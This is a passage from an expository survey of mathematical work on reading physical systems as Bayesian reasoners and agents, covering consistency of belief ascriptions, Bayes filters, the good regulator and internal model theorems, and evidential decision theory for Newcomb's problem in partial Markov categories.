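whenever input s can take the machine from y to y′. Here x is a hypothesis and P(s|y) is the sum of ψ(x|y) φ(s|x) over all hypotheses. Dividing by P(s|y) gives Bayes' formula. If P(s|y) is 0, the equation requires nothing, because Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe after an input that one was certain would not come.

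Take a machine that counts heads and tails, and let the hypotheses be the possible biases b of a coin. We read state (h,t) as the distribution Beta(h+1, t+1), whose density is proportional to b^h (1−b)^t. In state (0,0), every bias is equally likely. After three heads and one tail the belief is Beta(4,2), with mean 2/3. Now the machine receives another head:

```
 belief in state (3,1), Beta(4,2)          20 b³ (1−b)
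 times the probability of heads, b         20 b⁴ (1−b)
 divided by the predicted 2/3              30 b⁴ (1−b)
 belief in state (4,1), Beta(5,2)          30 b⁴ (1−b)
```

The last two lines agree, and the same calculation works for every state and input.

The counter cannot be read more simply as being certain that the bias equals the observed frequency. In state (3,1), it would be certain that the bias is 3/4, and a Bayesian reasoner with that certainty would keep it after another head. But the counter moves to (4,1), where it would be certain that the bias is 4/5. A reading that counts every toss twice also fails. It assigns Beta(7,3) to state (3,1), so the correct posterior after a head is Beta(8,3), but it assigns Beta(9,3) to (4,1).

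Virgo and colleagues also let the hidden state of the world change between inputs, so the machine has to track it. They prove that for a deterministic machine it is enough to check each step separately. If every step passes, the final belief equals the initial belief conditioned on the whole sequence of inputs at once.

### Noise and false beliefs

Some machines have no useful Bayesian reading. Suppose a one-bit memory stores the last coin toss. If it never makes a mistake, we can read it as knowing the result. If it stores the wrong value 1% of the time, reading it as 99% sure is inconsistent, even though it seems reasonable, because the equation compares the machine's new belief with the posterior given the input it actually received, and that posterior is certain.

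No other choice of probabilities helps. After a head, the memory can end up in either state, and the equation requires both states to have the posterior that follows from a head. The two states must therefore have the same belief, so the memory's state carries no information about anything. This assumes the reading gives heads a positive probability, but if it doesn't, the same argument works with tails. Virgo and colleagues prove this for every finite machine in which any input can lead from any state to any other.

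The equation depends only on which of the machine's transitions are possible, so an error rate of 1% is as bad as one of 50%. We could replace γ by its image under the functor S from the first section without changing which readings are consistent, although the beliefs themselves still contain probabilities. This is a serious limit on a theory of physical systems, because physical memories usually have some chance of error. Virgo and colleagues expect similar equations to exist for approximate inference, but don't supply them.

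The definition is much more lenient about false beliefs. If a device feeds the counter alternating heads and tails, the counter's belief after 1,000 inputs is Beta(501,501). The counter is nearly sure that the coin is fair and that the tosses are independent, although anyone watching could predict the next one. The reading is still consistent. Virgo and colleagues want to allow this because a system that reasons well in one environment may end up in another. They contrast their approach with the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that derives a system's model from the dynamics of its actual surroundings.

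### Updating in parts and in sequence

Bart Jacobs had already used the diagram for the deterministic case to define conjugate priors, which are families of distributions where a Bayesian update of any member gives another member. Statisticians value them because a program can update a belief by changing only a few parameters, such as the two counts above. Virgo and colleagues start instead from a machine that changes some numbers, and use the same diagram to ask whether those numbers could be the parameters of a belief. Every known conjugate prior therefore gives an example of a machine with a consistent reading.

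A larger model of the world usually consists of several processes, and it would be convenient to invert them separately. Smithe (2020), in *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically*, shows that this gives the same update as inverting the whole. For the garden's kernels f and g and the distribution p over the sky, the rule is

```
 inverse of g∘f at p   =   (inverse of f at p) ∘ (inverse of g at f∘p)
```

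Suppose the sprinkler is off. Inverting g with prior probabilities of 0.48 for dry soil and 0.52 for wet soil gives a probability of 0.085 that the soil is dry and 0.915 that it is wet. We saw in the first section that the sky is sunny with probability 1 if the soil is dry and 0.23 if it is wet. Combining these gives a probability of 0.30 that the sky is sunny. Inverting g∘f directly gives the same result, 0.168/0.568.

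Inverting g requires the distribution of the soil, so the prior has to pass forwards before the evidence can pass back. Category theorists call this two-way pattern a lens. *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021) notes that for continuous variables the two sides may differ on outcomes of probability 0.

For finite variables, the rule follows easily from the fact that, once the state of the soil is known, the sky gives no further information about the sprinkler. Smithe's (2023) thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, uses the rule to build models of predictive coding, in which some neurons carry predictions towards the senses and others carry prediction errors back. It connects small circuits into hierarchies using lenses. Smithe proposes this as an explanation of why connections in the cortex run in both directions. The construction starts from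 a statistical model and produces a system that performs the inference, so it doesn't establish whether an observer can read an existing system as a Bayesian reasoner.

When the world changes over time, the corresponding tool is the Bayes filter, which infers the present hidden state from all observations so far. Fritz, Klingler and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Markov Models and the Bayes Filter in Categorical Probability*, prove that in every Markov category with conditionals the filter can work recursively, predicting the next state and then conditioning on the next observation without returning to earlier ones. Suppose the soil is wet today, which makes the probability of a sunny sky 0.23, and each day's sky has a 0.8 probability of matching the previous day's. The predicted probability of a sunny sky tomorrow is then 0.34. If the soil is wet again tomorrow, conditioning reduces this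 to 0.09.

When the variables are Gaussian, the same recursion gives the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. In Rel+, it gives a filter that tracks which states are possible, and this filter appears to be new. Fritz and colleagues also show that the sequence of posteriors is a Markov chain. For example, if an eavesdropper is guessing a hidden state, their past beliefs don't help predict their future beliefs once their present belief is known. David Blackwell had proved this for finite variables, and the categorical proof extends it to all standard Borel spaces.

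### Readings as maps into an ideal reasoner

Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, connects the filter to interpretation maps. A unifilar machine produces a random output, but its present state, input and output together fix its next state. A functor B turns any process κ with hidden states into its ideal Bayesian filter, a unifilar machine whose states are probability distributions over the hidden ones. A functor F goes the other way and simply forgets that a machine is unifilar. Virgo proves that these functors are adjoint, so for every unifilar machine α,

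```
 maps F(α) → κ     correspond one-to-one to     maps α → B(κ)
```

where the maps must respect outputs and updates. A map on the left draws a random hidden state for each state of α. The corresponding map on the right is a function that returns the distribution behind the draw, which makes it an interpretation map. A consistent reading is thus a structure-preserving function from the machine into an ideal reasoner. For the counter, this function sends (3,1) to Beta(4,2). For the Kalman filter, it sends a mean and a covariance matrix to a Gaussian distribution.

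This theorem requires a category in which the distributions on an object themselves form an object. FinStoch doesn't qualify, because its objects are finite sets and even a coin has infinitely many possible biases, but the category of standard Borel spaces does. The theorem adds to the original definition by showing that conjugate priors, Kalman filters and interpretation maps are instances of one construction. The definition itself still doesn't depend on category theory, and the one-line equation above is enough for finite machines.

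### Adding goals and actions

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the definition from machines that only update beliefs to machines that also act on them. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) consists of hidden states, actions, observations and rewards, with a kernel that gives the probabilities of the next hidden state and observation for each state and action. An agent that can't see the hidden state can act optimally by keeping a Bayesian belief about it and choosing the best action for that belief.

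A machine can be read as solving a POMDP if its beliefs update consistently, taking its own actions into account, and its output in every state is the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state. The rewards are part of the reading, and the machine never observes them. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine together with such a reading an agent.

Their example comes from a 1978 article by Edward Sondik. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, and its output is 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Two of its states behave as follows:

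| State m | Output | Next state after input 1 | Next state after input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

These numbers match exactly how the probability of hidden state 1 should change in Sondik's problem. In hidden state 2, action 1 earns 4 and action 2 earns 3. In hidden state 1, action 1 loses 4 and action 2 earns nothing. (Biehl and Virgo print these amounts with the opposite signs, but the machine's outputs are optimal only if the printed figures are costs.) If only immediate earnings mattered, the machine should switch to action 2 at m = 0.2. The optimal threshold is lower because the actions also affect the next hidden state and how much the next observation reveals about it.

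### One counter, two beliefs

A machine that has one consistent reading often has others. Virgo and colleagues describe a second reading of the counter that uses only k, the number of heads minus the number of tails. In this reading, the coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and the probability that it favours heads is 1/(1 + 3^−k). (The formula in the paper contains a misprint.) State (3,1) therefore represents a 90% probability that the coin favours heads. One more head raises this to 96%, as Bayes' rule requires.

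The two readings diverge sharply with more data, though the counter's dynamics favour neither. After 30 heads and 28 tails, the reasoner in the first reading believes the coin is close to fair, with an expected bias of 0.52, while the one in the second is still 90% sure that the coin lands heads three times out of four.

The second reading exists because the difference between the counts is an abstraction of the counter, in the sense defined earlier. Subtracting the counts and then updating gives the same result as updating and then subtracting, so the square commutes. Any consistent reading of the coarse machine therefore gives a reading of the detailed one. A more detailed description of a system can add readings but never removes those from a coarser one.

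Virgo's unifilar machines allow fewer readings, because their outputs must match what the ascribed beliefs predict. In state (3,1), a counter that outputs its predictions would produce heads with probability 2/3 under the first reading and 0.7 under the second, so only one reading could fit. Most systems don't output their predictions.

Attributing goals as well as beliefs to a system leaves still more freedom in how to interpret it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider only a system's behaviour and ask in which environments, and for which goals, that behaviour would be optimal. The goal is always to make some success event happen at least once. In one of their examples, a system succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y, and it can't tell which has happened. Action A would then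 produce a second success in X, while action B would produce a first success in Y.

The optimal choice is B, since a second success adds nothing. We can describe the system as 90% sure that it is in X but indifferent to further success there, or as certain that it is in Y and still trying to succeed. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, though they ascribe very different beliefs. McGregor and colleagues call the updating in the second description "value-laden filtering", because it conditions on not having succeeded even if the system did succeed.

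McGregor and colleagues also prove that a behaviour is the unique optimum for some environment and goal exactly when it is deterministic. To show that any deterministic behaviour qualifies, it is enough to choose an environment in which the first departure from that behaviour makes success permanently impossible. Even a falling stone can therefore be read as a perfectly rational agent. Random behaviour can also be optimal, though not uniquely, for example when success is impossible whatever the system does. They describe this as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for telling agents from other systems by their behaviour.

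### The reply from the intentional stance

McGregor and colleagues reply to this objection by drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that describing something in terms of beliefs and goals is a stance an observer adopts. The observer could also describe the same thing in purely physical terms. McGregor and colleagues therefore consider it a strength that their framework permits many readings, since an observer can choose how to apply the stance as well as whether to adopt it. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

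This is a fair reply to anyone who expected the dynamics alone to reveal a system's one true belief. Virgo and colleagues add that facts from outside the system might still favour a reading, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for. But Dennett also had a test for when the stance is worth adopting, which was whether it predicts a system's behaviour better than a physical description does. Biehl and Virgo explicitly replace this test with consistency, which is much easier to achieve. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of such a test is a crucial limitation, because their framework doesn't determine which of the permitted readings is more natural or useful.

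The equation therefore defines when beliefs can be coherently ascribed to a system, but it doesn't define agency. It settles some disputes, since nobody can consistently read the counter as certain of the observed frequency. But defining an agent as a machine plus a reading doesn't determine which machines should be given a reading. To describe a thermostat as "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" rather than "it must switch exactly as it does or lose everything", we need to consider how short each description is, or how well it predicts the thermostat's behaviour in a different room. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, where a system only has to be the best among those with, say, the same memory. Their framework already allows such limits, but some of them break the link with belief updating. For a driver who can't remember which junctions they have passed,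 the best policy can be random, and no belief ascribed to the driver updates by value-laden filtering.

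## Regulators and internal models

If a system could control something well only by having a model of it, an observer could infer from its good control that it has beliefs. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved that good control does require a model. They wrote in the tradition of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and concluded that engineers have no choice but to build models, and that a brain can keep its owner alive efficiently only by forming a model of its surroundings.

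### What the 1970 proof shows

Conant and Ashby consider a system with state S, a regulator that takes action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. The probabilities of S are fixed, and a regulator is a kernel from S to R. It is optimal if the entropy of Z is as low as possible, which means that the outcome is as predictable as possible. Suppose a room reaches these temperatures by noon:

```
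                 heater on     heater off
 cold morning       20             15
 warm morning       25             20
```

Heating only on cold mornings always gives 20 degrees, so the entropy is 0.

Conant and Ashby's main lemma is that under an optimal regulator, each state of the system leads to just one outcome. If cold mornings sometimes led to 20 degrees and sometimes to 15, the regulator could shift probability towards whichever temperature was more common overall. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. If several actions lead to the same outcome, we can pick one action for each state. The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state S, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

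This doesn't cover every good regulator. If opening a window on warm mornings worked as well as switching off the heater, a good regulator could choose between them by tossing a coin, and its action would no longer be a function of S. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and describe such regulators as unnecessarily complex.

Conant and Ashby's definition of a model is a bigger problem, because it counts any regulator whose action is a function of S, and that function can be constant. If the room stayed at 20 degrees in any weather with the heater off, the best regulator would leave the heater off, and this would count as a model of the weather. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that a regulator which merely copied S would also qualify. He also objects that the proof gives the regulator direct access to S, although Conant and Ashby's diagram shows it receiving only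 the disturbances that affect S. The mathematician John Baez, quoted in a comment on Wentworth's post, got stuck on the paper too and complained that Conant and Ashby don't clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion.

Wentworth's repair starts with a regulator that has incomplete data and maximises expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it calculated the posterior distribution of S and used only that. (Wentworth wasn't sure that this holds for a regulator that minimises entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a version for that case.) But acting as if it calculated a posterior doesn't require the regulator to store one. To get that requirement, Wentworth adds a memory, a penalty for using it, and a task that the regulator learns only later.

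Suppose a doctor reads a scan, writes a note and discards the scan. The scan can leave the probability of a fracture at 10%, 50% or 90%. If the only later decision is whether to give a treatment that is worthwhile above a 30% probability, the note only needs to distinguish 10% from the other two. If the doctor might also have to decide on a treatment that is worthwhile only above 70%, the note has to distinguish all three. Wentworth proves that when the possible tasks are varied enough to separate every pair of posteriors, the smallest adequate note is equivalent to the posterior itself. This is a much better reason to say that a regulator contains a model, but it doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has only one task.

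### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a more precise result, the internal model principle, first proved for linear systems in the 1970s. According to the forum explanation *The Internal Model Principle*, every word of its usual statement needs explaining. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) restates the principle with plain sets and functions.

Take a greenhouse lamp that should be on when it is dark outside. At each step the outside changes from light to dark or back, and the controller senses only whether the lamp is currently wrong. If the lamp is right, the controller switches it over for the next step. If it is wrong, the controller leaves it alone for one step, which puts it back in phase. From then on there is no error to sense, so the controller has to alternate by itself:

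```
 outside     light ────▶ dark ────▶ light
               │           │          │
               ▼           ▼          ▼
 lamp         off  ────▶  on  ────▶  off
```

Wonham's theorem makes four assumptions. Every starting state must eventually lead into a set of states that match those of the outside world one to one. Every state in that set must be on target. While the system is on target, the controller's next state must depend only on its present state, a condition known as error feedback. Finally, the controller's states must, over time, distinguish all the states of the outside world. If these assumptions hold, the controller's dynamics contain a faithful copy of the outside world's. Wonham compares this to Mark Twain's training as a river pilot, in which an instructor told Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one before his eyes.

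### Models as structure-preserving maps

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, separate the definition of a model from the assumptions that guarantee one. For systems without inputs, M models X if there is a function μ from the states of X to the states of M such that every state of M describes at least one state of X, and

```
 μ(next state of x)  =  next state of μ(x)
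```

When the systems take inputs, a second map translates the inputs. The equation is the commuting square of causal abstraction, with time steps in place of mechanisms, so any coarse description with its own dynamics counts as a model. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that some models are trivial. For example, a lamp timer models the pair consisting of itself and an unrelated clock, because the map can discard the clock's state.

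They reconstruct the internal model principle from four assumptions:

1. The system consists of an environment that nothing else affects, a plant (the thing to be controlled) and a controller.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches a set of on-target states and stays there.
3. Within that set, the controller runs without using its inputs.
4. Each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system in that set.

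The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. The fourth is needed to show that it models the environment, as the principle's name suggests. Baltieri and colleagues find this fourth assumption hard to motivate. For example, the greenhouse timer might also display a day of the week, which someone may have set wrongly. The same darkness outside can then occur with any of seven displays, so the timer's state isn't a function of what is outside. The timer works as well as before, but it no longer models the environment in this sense.

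They also consider the third assumption strong. If the target allows a margin of error and there is noise, a controller has to keep reacting to stay within the margin.

### From models to beliefs

To connect this definition with interpretation maps, Baltieri and colleagues turn μ around. Suppose the outside now repeats a cycle of four states:

```
 sunny day ──▶ clear night ──▶ cloudy day ──▶ cloudy night ──▶ sunny day
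```

The lamp is off on both days and on during both nights. Reversing μ sends "off" to the set {sunny day, cloudy day} and "on" to the set of both nights. This is a process in Rel+ because every controller state corresponds to at least one state outside. We can read it as a belief without probabilities, where the controller believes that it is either a sunny day or a cloudy day when the lamp is off.

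The main theorem is that these beliefs satisfy the consistency equation for Bayesian filtering, interpreted in Rel+. The observer has to ascribe to the controller a model of the outside in which either kind of night can follow either kind of day. A clear night actually always follows a sunny day, so a good reasoner who saw the sun would predict a clear night. The controller ignores such observations, which is consistent only if they make no difference to what comes next in the model ascribed to it.

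The proof uses string diagrams and a property called positivity, which holds in every Markov category with conditionals. Positivity means that if two successive steps together give a deterministic result, that result is independent of what happened in between. Here, the lamp will certainly be on after a day, whichever kind of night follows.

The theorem connects two notions of "model" that had developed separately, but Baltieri and colleagues point out that the beliefs it yields are unusually simple. Observations never affect them, and beliefs belonging to different controller states never overlap.

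### A thermostat as two coupled machines

Even an ordinary thermostat doesn't fit this account. Suppose heating raises a room's temperature by one degree per step, and not heating lowers it by one. The thermostat then senses the new temperature. A reading of 19 or less switches the heater on, 21 or more switches it off, and 20 changes nothing. Starting from 19 degrees with the heater on, this gives a cycle:

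```
 present state      new temperature      next state
 (on,  19)                20             (on,  20)
 (on,  20)                21             (off, 21)
 (off, 21)                20             (off, 20)
 (off, 20)                19             (on,  19)
```

The thermostat can't ignore its readings, so the third assumption fails. At 20 degrees it can be on or off, so its state also isn't a function of the temperature.

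Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, cover such cases with a different notion of model. They describe the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines. The agent has states x, a function r that gives its action, and a function u that gives its next state. The environment has states y and a function e that gives its next state together with a sensor reading s. One step of the coupled system is

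```
 action     =  r(x)
 (y′, s)    =  e(y, action)
 x′         =  u(x, s)
```

For the thermostat, x is "on" or "off", y is the temperature, and s equals y′.

An observer then chooses a good set G, the combined states that count as success. Here, G contains every pair in which the temperature is 19, 20 or 21. G can also concern the agent's own state, as when an animal regulates its body temperature. Under the theorem, the observer can still ascribe to the animal a model of its environment.

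Being in G now doesn't guarantee staying there. If the room is at 21 with the heater on, it reaches 22 at the next step. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a regulating set R as a non-empty part of G that the system never leaves once it is inside. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. The thermostat qualifies because of its cycle:

```
 R = { (on,19), (on,20), (off,20), (off,21) }
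```

### Reading beliefs off the regulating set

R determines a belief map ψ, which assigns to each state of the agent the environment states that occur with it in R. G determines a normative map φ in the same way, which gives the environment states that would satisfy the agent's goal:

| Thermostat | Belief ψ | Goal φ |
|---|---|---|
| on | {19, 20} | {19, 20, 21} |
| off | {20, 21} | {19, 20, 21} |

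The beliefs overlap at 20, which the earlier definition doesn't allow.

We can check an update that starts with the heater on and the belief {19, 20}. A perfect reasoner would expect heating to lead to 20 or 21. If the reading is then 20, it concludes that the temperature is exactly 20. The thermostat stays on, and the belief for "on" is still {19, 20}. This contains the right answer but is less precise, because a thermostat with two states can't keep track of three temperatures.

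Virgo and colleagues allow for this by letting the reasoner forget. If B is the present belief and a the action, the ideal new belief after reading s is

```
 update(B, a, s)  =  all y′ such that e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B
```

A belief map is consistent if the belief assigned to the agent's next state always contains this set. That belief may contain more, whereas the probabilistic equation in the previous section requires an exact match. The current belief rules out a reading of 19 with the heater on, so that reading would give the empty set and put no constraint on the next belief.

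Their Lemma 3.2 is that the system never leaves R exactly when ψ is consistent, taking the actual environment as the agent's model. The proof rewrites one condition as the other:

```
 the system never leaves R
   ⇔  whenever (x, y) is in R, so is (x′, y′)
   ⇔  whenever y is in ψ(x), y′ is in ψ(x′)
   ⇔  for every x and s,  update(ψ(x), r(x), s)  ⊆  ψ(u(x, s))
```

Theorem 3.4 extends this to the whole definition of regulation. An agent is a good regulator with sets G and R exactly when it is a "subjective" good regulator with maps φ and ψ, because the conditions match one by one:

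| Seen from outside | Ascribed to the agent |
|---|---|
| The system never leaves R | Beliefs update consistently |
| R is not empty | In at least one state, the belief is not empty |
| R lies inside G | In every state, the belief implies that the goal is met |

Every good regulator has a model in the sense that an observer can always interpret it as having one. The theorem assumes almost nothing, so it covers all good regulators but gives no information about how they work inside. Virgo and colleagues describe the two maps as the regulating set and the good set "in disguise". The environment in the theorem doesn't have to be the real one. If the thermostat would also succeed in a room that cools differently, an observer can interpret it as having a model of that room.

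### The doorstop

Such a model can be trivial. A doorstop has one state, one action and one possible sensor value, so ψ assigns it the whole set R as a belief that never changes, however complicated R and the environment are. This interpretation is consistent because the system never leaves R. Similarly, a broken thermostat would count as a good regulator in a room that stayed between 19 and 21 degrees by itself.

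Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence. Researchers in artificial life have built many simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model, and the theorem has to be true of them too. The theorem therefore doesn't support Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should begin by building a model. A detective is at the other extreme from the doorstop, because the detective's state changes to reflect which suspects the evidence has ruled out. Virgo and colleagues say that the detective is more "intertwined" with the environment, because the solution depends on feedback between the two, but they don't define this or offer a way to measure it. The thermostat lies between the detective and the doorstop, whose state rules out nothing, because the thermostat's state rules out one of the three temperatures.

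Shared information might be a useful measure of how much of a model of the world a regulator contains. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) treats the world and the regulator as computer programs. A good regulator makes the world's output simpler, meaning that a shorter program can produce it. The regulator contains a model of the world to the extent that knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world. If the regulator simplifies the output by Δ bits and shares M bits with the world, then under a prior that favours short programs, the probability of that world and regulator given the output is at most a constant times 2^(M−Δ). Regulators that simplify the output a lot while sharing little information with the world are therefore improbable.

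A regulator can still greatly simplify a system's output while containing almost no information about the system, as a switch that silences a complicated siren does. Ruffini's bound makes this pairing of switch and siren improbable because it conditions only on the silence, which has simpler explanations. Someone who had also heard the siren with the switch off would have no reason to doubt that the switch silences it.

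### What the observer chooses

According to Virgo and colleagues, an observer has to make three choices before ascribing a model: what to treat as the agent, what its goal is, and how it achieves that goal. The last choice matters when there are several regulating sets. Suppose the observer extends the acceptable range for the room to 18 to 22 degrees. The old R still qualifies, but so does a larger set that includes the thermostat's recovery from a bad start:

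| Thermostat | Belief from the old R | Belief from the largest R |
|---|---|---|
| on | {19, 20} | {18, 19, 20, 21} |
| off | {20, 21} | {19, 20, 21, 22} |

The thermostat's behaviour is the same in both columns, and both belief maps are consistent. But the dynamics still impose limits. If the goal were to stay at 19 or 20 degrees, there would be no regulating set, because the thermostat always goes on to 21.

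Virgo and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set together, which they think category theory is well suited to do. One could also score the choices numerically, or argue from biology that an organism's basic goal is to continue existing. These are only suggestions so far, and the doorstop would also meet the biological criterion if we counted remaining a doorstop as its goal.

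### What the categorical work contributed

The final theorem and its proof use only sets and functions. Virgo and colleagues draw one string diagram to show how the machines are connected, but the argument does not depend on it.

Category theory contributed more earlier in this work. The 2021 definition of interpretation maps came from a diagram for conjugate priors. That diagram makes sense in any Markov category, so Baltieri and colleagues could use it in Rel+ to get beliefs without probabilities. Virgo and colleagues then found a simpler and stronger theorem about such beliefs, but they moved away from Rel+ to do so. Their belief map can assign the empty set, which Rel+ forbids, and their consistency condition is an inclusion, whereas string diagrams express equations. The categorical work seems to have helped researchers find a good definition that they could then use without category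 theory.

*Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (Baltieri and Virgo, 2026) gives category theory a larger role. The standard way to make a nondeterministic machine deterministic is to track the set of states it could be in. The usual version for random machines tracks a distribution over states but never conditions it on the machine's outputs. The same approach, applied to the set of possible states of the heated room, would take {19, 20} to {20, 21} and leave it there even after a reading of 20. Baltieri and Virgo show that the same general construction produces Bayesian filtering if each step of the machine generates its output and next state together. Their definition covers both probability distributions and finite non-empty sets, so Bayes' rule and the possibilistic update, before any forgetting, are both cases of this construction.

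That result concerns updating and isn't a probabilistic version of the regulator theorem. Virgo and colleagues expect their theorem to extend easily to machines with several possible next states, but say that the extension to random machines is "not obvious". Suppose the thermostat's sensor reads one degree too low 1% of the time. Eventually it will read 20 when the room has just reached 21, the heater will stay on, and the temperature will rise to 22. No non-empty part of the original G is then safe forever, so the thermostat isn't a good regulator by the present definition. A useful definition would have to allow some rate of failure or set a time limit, and it is unclear what beliefs would then correspond to R.

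## Newcomb's problem in partial Markov categories

Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, an agent takes the best action for the beliefs ascribed to it. "Best" is ambiguous when an action is evidence about something it can't affect. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

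Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. In evidential decision theory, the value of an action is the expected payoff given that the agent takes it:

```
 one box       0.9 × 1,000,000  +  0.1 × 0          =  900,000
 both boxes    0.1 × 1,001,000  +  0.9 × 1,000      =  101,000
```

An evidential reasoner therefore takes one box. In causal decision theory, the value of an action is the expected payoff if someone set the action from outside. The choice can't change a prediction already made. If the million is there with probability m, one box is worth $1,000,000m and both are worth $1,000,000m + $1,000. A causal reasoner therefore takes both, gaining an extra $1,000 whatever m is.

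Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two values as E(U|A=a) and E(U(a)), where U(a) is the payoff an agent would get if an intervention set the action to a. The difference between them is the one between seeing and doing in the vitamin example. Sjölander finds that decades of debate have produced no consensus on which value should guide a choice.

### A constraint that does nothing

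In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) look for a minimal language for stating and solving problems like Newcomb's evidentially. They draw the agent and the predictor as two separate boxes, then add the constraint that the prediction matches the action.

An ordinary Markov category can't include a box that forces the action and the prediction to agree. The box would take both as inputs, let the process continue if they agree, and stop it if they differ. It would have no output, and the normalisation rule of Markov categories makes any such box equivalent to discarding its inputs. If the agent and the predictor each choose independently and uniformly at random, all four combinations have probability 1/4 with or without the box.

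One could instead let the box output "agree" or "differ", calculate the joint distribution, and condition on "agree". That works in FinStoch, but the conditioning then happens outside the diagram, as a calculation on the finished distribution.

A partial Markov category keeps copying, discarding and conditionals but drops the normalisation rule, so processes can fail. In the finite case, each column of a matrix is a subdistribution, meaning that its entries may sum to less than 1, and the missing probability is the probability of failure. Discarding the output of a process leaves the probability that it succeeded.

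Di Lavore and Román also add a comparator, which takes two values, outputs their common value if they are equal, and fails otherwise. One of its axioms is that copying a value and comparing the copies changes nothing. They call a partial Markov category with comparators "discrete".

### The solution, diagram by diagram

Their version has a perfect predictor and these payoffs:

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
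|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1001 | 1 |

In the model, the box marked "=" is a comparator whose output we discard:

```
 [ agent ]──────●─────────────────┐
                └───┐             │
                  [ = ]       [ payoff ]── utility
                ┌───┘             │
 [ predictor ]──●─────────────────┘
```

The agent and the predictor each start with probability 1/2 for either option. The comparator removes the two combinations in which they differ, leaving 1/4 for each of the other two.

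To evaluate taking one box, we observe that the agent has done so, which means comparing the action with the fixed value "one":

```
 [ one ]────────────┐
                  [ = ]
                ┌───┘
 [ agent ]──────●─────────────────┐
                └───┐             │
                  [ = ]       [ payoff ]── utility
                ┌───┘             │
 [ predictor ]──●─────────────────┘
```

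After this comparison, the wire can only carry the value "one". The axioms let us replace the agent's box with that value, as long as we keep the probability of the observation as a factor:

```
 1/2  ×

 [ one ]────────●─────────────────┐
                └───┐             │
                  [ = ]       [ payoff ]── utility
                ┌───┘             │
 [ predictor ]──●─────────────────┘
```

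The remaining comparator now checks the prediction against "one", so the same step applies again:

```
 1/2 × 1/2  ×

 [ one ]────────┐
            [ payoff ]── 1000
 [ one ]────────┘
```

The result is a subdistribution with probability 1/4 on 1000 and the remaining 3/4 missing. Normalisation divides by the total probability of success, which gives 1000 with certainty. Repeating the steps for taking both boxes gives 1 with certainty, so the evidential answer is to take one box.

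Normalising matters because an action shouldn't lose value merely because it is rare. If only one agent in 10,000 took one box, the average payoffs before normalisation would be 0.05 for one box and about 0.5 for both, which reverses the ranking. After normalisation, they are again 1000 and 1.

In *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024) turn the diagrams into short programs with lines such as "observe prediction = choice". They prove that normalising after every line gives the same final answer as normalising once at the end. For an imperfect predictor, they give matching pairs weight 0.8 and the others weight 0.2. With $1 in the clear box and up to $10 in the opaque one, the expected payoff is $8 for taking only the opaque box and $3 for taking both. Using weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with the original payoffs gives the 900,000 and 101,000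 above.

### Exact observations

Comparators are a problem for continuous variables because the probability that a measurement equals exactly 2.1 is 0, so comparing it with 2.1 always fails and leaves nothing to normalise. *Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) handles this with a construction that was already in the 2023 paper. The construction starts with any Markov category with conditionals and adds, for each fixed value x, a box that means "observe x". Its main axiom is that observing x on a wire and keeping the wire is the same as observing x and starting a new wire with the value x.

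Their main theorem is that any process built this way splits into two parts. One is an ordinary process that never fails and gives the normalised answer. The other contains a single observation and determines only how probable the evidence was. Conditionals in the original category are enough to calculate both. In their example, an unknown mean is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a measurement with standard deviation 1 gives 2.1. The method turns the observation into a Bayesian inversion, and the resulting density for the mean is about five times higher at 1 than at 0.

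The 2025 definition is also simpler because it drops the 2023 requirement that every conditional either fail with certainty or succeed with certainty on each input. In *Order in Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore, Román and colleagues (2025) prove abstractly that updating on evidence never makes the same evidence less probable. For example, if a test is right 90% of the time and half of the people tested have the condition, a first positive result has probability 0.5, and a second has probability 0.82 given the first.

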